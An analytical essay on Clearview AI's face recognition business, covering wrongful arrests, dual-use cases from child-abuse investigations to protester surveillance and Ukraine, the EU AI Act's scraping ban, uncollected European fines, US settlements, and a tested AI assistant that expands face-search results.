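The most commonly quoted figure for wrongful arrests comes from a Washington Post investigation of January 2025, which found that police had wrongly arrested eight Americans after a face recognition match. The figure covers all suppliers, and the Detroit cases, among the best known, involved another company's software. Clearview was involved in the case of Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent about six days in jail in 2022 over handbag thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Eight is a minimum, because police often don't disclose that a search led them to a suspect.

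Another case came to light in March 2026. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had identified a Tennessee woman as a suspect in a bank fraud, and she spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. According to press reports, the lead came from a Clearview search by police in neighbouring West Fargo.

Police forces and Clearview reply that a match is only a lead and that officers must confirm it before arresting anyone. This rule is sensible, and in Fargo checking the bank records would have been enough. But officers often confirm a match by comparing the two faces themselves or showing the picture to a witness. This is weak confirmation, because the software has searched billions of photographs for the people who look most like the suspect, so a stranger it returns is likely to fool a human too. Officers need other kinds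 of evidence, such as a phone record, an alibi or a receipt.

### If the match is right

Better software would address much of this. In the table, a hundredfold improvement cuts false matches from 70 per search to fewer than one. A campaign that based its case only on wrongful arrests would have to soften its demand as the technology improved, and a company could fairly ask what error rate the campaign would accept.

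Derrick Ingram's case is different because the police found the man they were looking for. Amnesty objected to how they used their ability to find him, and more accurate software would have made that problem worse. The same applies to the protesters in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong whom Reclaim Your Face mentioned in its letter. The coalition argued that even the fear of face recognition can suppress protest, and people have more reason to fear a tool that rarely fails.

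The Upper Tribunal's reasoning also applies more strongly as the software improves. The judges thought that Clearview's ability to identify individuals made it "such an ideal tool for behavioural monitoring". The more accurately the software matches photos to a person, the more that person's file can reveal, such as where they work, whom they love and which marches they attended.

The objection to accurate face recognition is therefore more durable, but it is also harder to win with. Nearly everyone agrees that police should not jail the wrong woman for five months. Fewer people would give up a reliable way to find a murderer to protect the anonymity of strangers, and the better the tool works, the greater the loss from a ban. Campaigners who want a ban and not just better testing have to argue that protecting anonymity is worth that loss. Stories about mistakes attract more attention but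 don't help them make that argument.

### The European ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage", a practice very similar to Clearview's method. The ban applies however accurate the software is, so it addresses objections to accurate tools as well as inaccurate ones.

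Campaigners can claim part of the credit for the ban on scraping. The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not include one, and the European Parliament added it in 2023, two years after its resolution had named Clearview. Reclaim Your Face had also urged the EU to use the Act against the company, but the amendments the coalition requested in its May 2022 letter did not include a ban on scraping. The coalition did not get its main demand, since the final law lets police use live face recognition in public for certain serious purposes and regulates later searches of recordings without banning them outright.

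The ban also has limits. It applies to building or adding to a database, but it is less clear whether it covers searching an existing one. It excludes scraping aimed at particular people, because that is not "untargeted". The Commission's guidelines also exempt collecting faces to train image generators, provided that nobody uses the result to recognise real people. National security is outside the Act, and Privacy International warned that a company may still find it worthwhile to build a banned product if governments remain free to buy it.

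The AI Act's largest gap for Clearview is geographical. The GDPR can apply to a company abroad that handles the data of people in Europe, but the AI Act mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there, so a company in America that scrapes Europeans' faces and sells searches to American police may fall outside it. Before the Act existed, Belgium's interior ministry admitted that its federal police had used Clearview unlawfully, and Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police €250,000 in 2021 for using it.

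The ban has so far done little to Clearview directly. After the October 2025 ruling, Privacy International listed reprimands in seven countries and a new criminal complaint against the company, but no case under the AI Act. In practice, the ban may deter a European competitor from starting, which would be useful but would leave Clearview's existing database intact.

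## Dual use and the question of who controls the capability

A ban on Clearview would stop useful searches along with harmful ones, because its software is dual-use. A dual-use capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends and is hard to build for only one of them. The term comes from export control, where officials apply it to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain chemicals and machine tools. Clearview's good and bad uses are harder to separate than those of such goods, since both can involve the same search.

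### One search, different ends

In 2019, investigators at the US Department of Homeland Security were trying to identify a man whose photograph had turned up among images of a young girl's abuse. Kashmir Hill later reported that a Clearview search found him in the background of a stranger's Instagram picture, standing behind a counter at a bodybuilding show in Las Vegas. That led agents to his name, and a court sentenced him to 35 years in prison. A database limited to pictures that people had agreed to share of themselves would have missed him. The search worked because other people had uploaded many of the pictures in Clearview's database, a feature that Canada's privacy commissioners objected to.

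Andrew Conlyn of Fort Myers, Florida, faced up to 15 years in prison over a 2017 car crash that killed his friend. Prosecutors said Conlyn had been driving, but he said a passer-by had pulled him from the passenger seat. A police body camera had filmed the passer-by, but nobody had taken his name. Conlyn's lawyer wrote to Clearview, which gave the lawyer free access, and a search identified the man. He confirmed Conlyn's account, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2022.

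Federal agents used the same kind of search to compile a file on a protester during Operation Metro Surge, an immigration crackdown that brought thousands of agents to Minneapolis. FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos* describes a court filing by Kevin Riach, the lawyer for Isaac Sant, one of 15 people charged after two federal investigations connected to the protests. Investigators gave Clearview a photograph of Sant and got back at least a dozen more. Some showed signs and other demonstrators, and one showed Sant at a bar. Riach says that others showed a different man with his pregnant wife and young daughter, and that the department's internal databases now link those pictures to Sant.

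This is a defence lawyer's account, but Riach filed more than 100 pages of the investigators' own reports with it. The reports contain no explanation of why the agents wanted the pictures. Clearview is meant for looking up suspects, so it matters a lot whether the agents suspected Sant of a crime before they searched. Riach argues that the investigation targeted protected protest without any suggestion that its targets had broken the law. In the Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are*, three current and former Homeland Security officials made the broader claim that ICE was using surveillance technology in Minneapolis to track citizens who had protested. They said Clearview was one of its two face recognition programs there.

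ID Tech Wire's *Court filing details Clearview AI use in Minnesota protest investigation* (2026) argues that lists of possible matches normally include wrong pictures, so what matters is whether investigators check them. That is a fair answer to the fear of a wrongful arrest, but it doesn't help the other man, whose family photographs may stay in a government file even if no one ever mistakes him for Sant.

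Nothing in the software separates these three searches. Each began with a photograph of an unknown or half-known person and ended with links to public pages. A developer could not disable the Minnesota search without also disabling the Las Vegas one, so on this evidence Clearview is dual-use. Even so, a child protection unit could have access while an immigration agency does not, and someone could check the reason for each search. How well these limits work depends on who controls access. In Conlyn's case the company decided, and it gave a defence lawyer access because he asked.

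The paired cases also can't show whether the good uses outweigh the bad ones. Clearview and its customers publicise their successes, while the Minnesota search became known only through a criminal case. Nobody outside the company has published a count of searches by purpose.

### Ukraine

Clearview offered Ukraine its service for free in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The company said that more than 2 billion of its pictures came from VKontakte, a Russian social network, and suggested using them to identify the dead, reunite refugees with their families and check people at roadblocks. Ukraine's vice prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed that the service was used to tell Russian families that their soldiers had died, which Biometric Update also reported. By mid-April, according to the Washington Post, Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead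 or captured soldiers. Volunteers had contacted the families of 582 of the dead, sometimes sending photographs of the bodies.

Fedorov called the messages a courtesy to mothers, who could then collect their sons' remains. Russians also learned from the messages about losses that their government was hiding. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, used the return of the dead to test an audience's opposition to Clearview. He said such a use "does complicate the story", according to the Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy civil liberties* (2023).

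The Reclaim Your Face coalition objected that a surveillance company was using a humanitarian crisis to make its product seem normal. Other critics worried that a false match at a roadblock could get a civilian killed, with no court examining the match first. The coalition's point about publicity is fair, since Clearview has featured Ukraine prominently in its marketing, but a country under invasion could accept that point and still want the tool.

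Ukraine is a harder case than Florida or Minnesota because a single search could serve both a humane and a hostile purpose. A message to a dead soldier's mother may be both a kindness and an act of psychological warfare, and asking users to state their purpose would not separate the two. Clearview also decided who could use its software in the war, and said it had not offered it to Russia. Most people in Europe would probably agree with that decision, but no public authority made it.

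### The companies that held back

Google and Facebook could both identify strangers from photographs before Clearview existed, or at least before the public had heard of it. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built such a technology and decided to withhold it. Allyn (2023) revisited that decision in *'Too dangerous'*, after Clearview and its competitors had made it look unusual. Hill described a 2017 demonstration at Facebook in which an engineer wore a phone strapped to a hat, and the phone spoke the name of the colleague in front of him. In WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*, she said she had first thought Clearview was a technological breakthrough, then learned that both companies had developed the capability earlier.

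These accounts are consistent but not independent, since most of the later ones go back to Schmidt's remark and Hill's reporting. The restraint was also narrower than it sounds. Facebook and Google held back a public search engine for strangers' faces, but they did make faceprints of their users to sort and label photographs. Both later settled claims under the Illinois biometric law, Facebook for $650 million and Google for $100 million.

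Their motives may have been mixed as well. A SiliconANGLE (2023) review of Hill's book on Clearview repeated the book's judgement that Facebook "could afford to bide its time" until another company went first. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 but kept the code. More recently, a University of Georgia news feed carried a report that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had put face recognition code for its smart glasses into an app on millions of phones.

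About six years passed between Schmidt's remark and Clearview's founding. Voluntary restraint probably helped to delay a public face search engine, and legislators could have used the time to write rules, but the US Congress passed none. A start-up with no customers has less to lose than a large company with popular products and a reputation to protect. Once the components were cheap, restraint by the leading companies was no longer enough to keep such a search engine from being built. Anyone can now pay for a similar search from PimEyes. When Hill and Zittrain demonstrated the service at Harvard, it found more than a dozen other pictures of Hill and no lookalikes.

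Writers on the control of powerful AI have made little use of the Clearview case. It comes up far more often in debates about privacy and policing, where scholars have worked out what it means.

### The websites' letters and Clearview's promises

Several websites whose pictures Clearview copied told it to stop, but none of them is known to have sued, and Clearview's database has kept growing. Twitter wrote first, in January 2020. According to Fortune, it demanded that Clearview stop taking data "for any reason" and delete what it had. Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo followed.

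American law gave the websites little help against scraping. A federal appeals court held in 2019, and again in 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that copying public web pages probably does not break the main US anti-hacking law. The plaintiffs in a later class action against Clearview did not allege hacking. Websites can still block scrapers by technical means, but Clearview needs only one copy of a picture, and the same picture often appears on several sites.

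Clearview has also promised to limit itself. In *Statement from Hoan Ton-That, CEO Clearview AI* (2023), Ton-That told a US Senate forum on AI that government agencies used the product to investigate crimes after the fact, not in real time. The campaign group Fight for the Future objected to the invitation, comparing it to "inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety" (quoted in Biometric Update's *AI insight forum draws flak with Clearview invitation*).

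Clearview's early record gives reason to doubt promises that only Clearview enforces. Its leaked client list was broader than its public statements suggested. According to the plaintiffs in the class action, the company also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. Its later controls, such as requiring a case number, are improvements, but the company can withdraw them, and its leadership has already changed. Ton-That stepped down as chief executive at the end of 2024, and Hal Lambert, a Republican fundraiser, became one of his two successors.

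### Fines that nobody has collected

European regulators went much further than Twitter, which sent Clearview a letter. They fined the company, and each fine in the table came with an order to delete data or stop the unlawful processing.

| Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million, still under appeal in late 2026 |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
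| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, and the company is not known to have paid any of it. Clearview has no office or assets in the EU for a regulator to seize, and American courts do not normally enforce another government's penalties. It might not have been able to pay anyway. A retired judge who mediated the American class action attested that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

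Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, found Clearview in breach in 2021 and ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. Clearview appealed to a tribunal, which also found breaches. The company withdrew its appeal in August 2023, before the tribunal decided what Clearview had to do about the breaches. Press reports in early 2024, based on Clearview's earlier statements to the tribunal, suggested that it was still collecting Australians' images. In August 2024 the OAIC decided not to spend more resources on the company. The order still stands, but the OAIC has not said that Clearview obeyed it.

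The Dutch regulator found Clearview hard to reach as a company, so its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said in 2024 that the regulator would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb went further and filed a criminal complaint on 28 October 2025. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), Austrian law could expose Clearview's executives to jail. They would be most at risk if they travelled to Europe. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* has a misleading headline, because noyb can only ask a prosecutor to bring charges, and no prosecutor is known to have done so.

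Vlačihová, who treats Clearview in *60 miliard tváří* as a test of Europe's ability to enforce its privacy law, is right that the test is going badly if the aim was to delete Europeans' faceprints or punish the company. But regulators also wanted to keep their own police from using the tool, and they did much better at that. Clearview left Canada in 2020 during a joint investigation by several commissioners, and Sweden fined its police for using the app. Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview, leaving one big facial recognition market* concluded that rulings around the world had left the company with mainly one market, American law enforcement.

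Both readings are correct because regulators have more power over Clearview's users in their own countries than over the company itself. A Swedish authority can fine the Swedish police, but it cannot easily make a company in New York delete a file. Joint action therefore closed markets to Clearview, while Europeans' faces stayed in a database that American agencies search.

### Two American settlements

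American courts have jurisdiction over Clearview, and the most effective limit on its business came from a case in one of them. In May 2022 the company settled the ACLU's lawsuit in Illinois by accepting a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to serve state or local agencies in Illinois, including police, until May 2027, and to let the state's residents opt out of searches. Federal agencies were exempt, so ICE can use Clearview in Chicago even though the city's police cannot.

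The separate class action, combining lawsuits from several states, sought money for people in the database. Clearview had little cash, so the lawyers negotiated a share of the company. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *In re Clearview AI*, people in the database would have received the value of a 23% stake if Clearview was sold or listed on the stock market. The court-appointed settlement master could also sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue over a set period. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at Clearview's January 2024 valuation of $225 million.

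The settlement would not have limited Clearview's business any further. A group of states objected to this, and Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that they wanted at least an opt-out for everyone in the country. The settlement also created an odd incentive, since people who had sued because Clearview used their faces would have earned more if it sold more searches.

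A federal appeals court cancelled the approval of the settlement on 13 July 2026, but for a different reason. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI*, Hamilton (2026) held that nobody had separately represented the people who would get one share. The unequal payments might be reasonable, since state laws differ, but people from the favoured states could not agree to them on everyone's behalf.

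The court saw no inherent problem with the ownership stake or with the lack of limits on Clearview. It thought that the company was unlikely to agree to give up its business model, and that a trial might have used up Clearview's money before it paid anyone. The case has gone back to the lower court, and a new settlement may be quite different. But the ruling suggests that the class action is unlikely to shut the database down.

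### Rules made by the buyers

With most private sales barred and many foreign markets closed, the main limits on searches are now the ones American agencies set for themselves. These rules are fairly easy to get around. A New York police spokesperson told the SPLC, for *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit* (2022), that the department's practices before March 2020 neither authorised nor specifically prohibited services like Clearview. Officers used the app heavily under those practices.

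The department then adopted a policy that normally restricts searches to its own arrest photographs unless a senior official approves. In 2025 the news site The City reported that a detective had identified a student protester with help from the city's fire department, which had its own Clearview account. Restricting one agency may do little if its officers can get help from another agency with access.

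Contracts can limit the purpose of searches, but agencies tend to describe purposes broadly. Will (2026) reported in *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons* that the Interior Department's Missing and Murdered Unit will use Clearview to find missing people and crime victims. Few people would object to that, but the contract papers also list "suspects nationwide". ICE's contract covers assaults on its officers, which is close to the reason Homeland Security gave for its Minnesota investigations, so the searches there may have complied with the contract.

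Outsiders can rarely check how the government uses AI. Riach knows of two uses during the Minnesota operation and has asked the court to make the government reveal the rest. If prosecutors had not charged Sant, he would probably never have learned that the file existed.

### A general AI model joins the search

In September 2026 WIRED revealed that Clearview was testing InquiryIQ, an AI assistant that takes a name, location or other details from a possible face-search match and searches the web for more. According to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, the results can include those details and the person's associates. The prototype used a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

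Clearview calls InquiryIQ an "analyst assistant" and says it has not released the tool to police. It also says that a human would have to verify the results, and that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found something. That record would be useful, since a manual search through dozens of web pages may leave none. But automation would also make verification harder. If such a tool had started from the stranger's photographs in Sant's results, it could have added the stranger's employer and address to the file, and each new detail would have made the mistake look more convincing.

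InquiryIQ also gives another company some control. Clearview owns its database and face-matching software, but a firm that supplies a general model can set terms of use and cut off a customer that breaks them. Twitter had less direct power in 2020, when Clearview could ignore its letter and keep copying photos. The supplier's power is still limited, because Clearview could switch to another supplier or run a freely available model on its own computers. A refusal by xAI would stop InquiryIQ only if the alternatives were much worse or the other suppliers also refused, and even then the face search would work as before.
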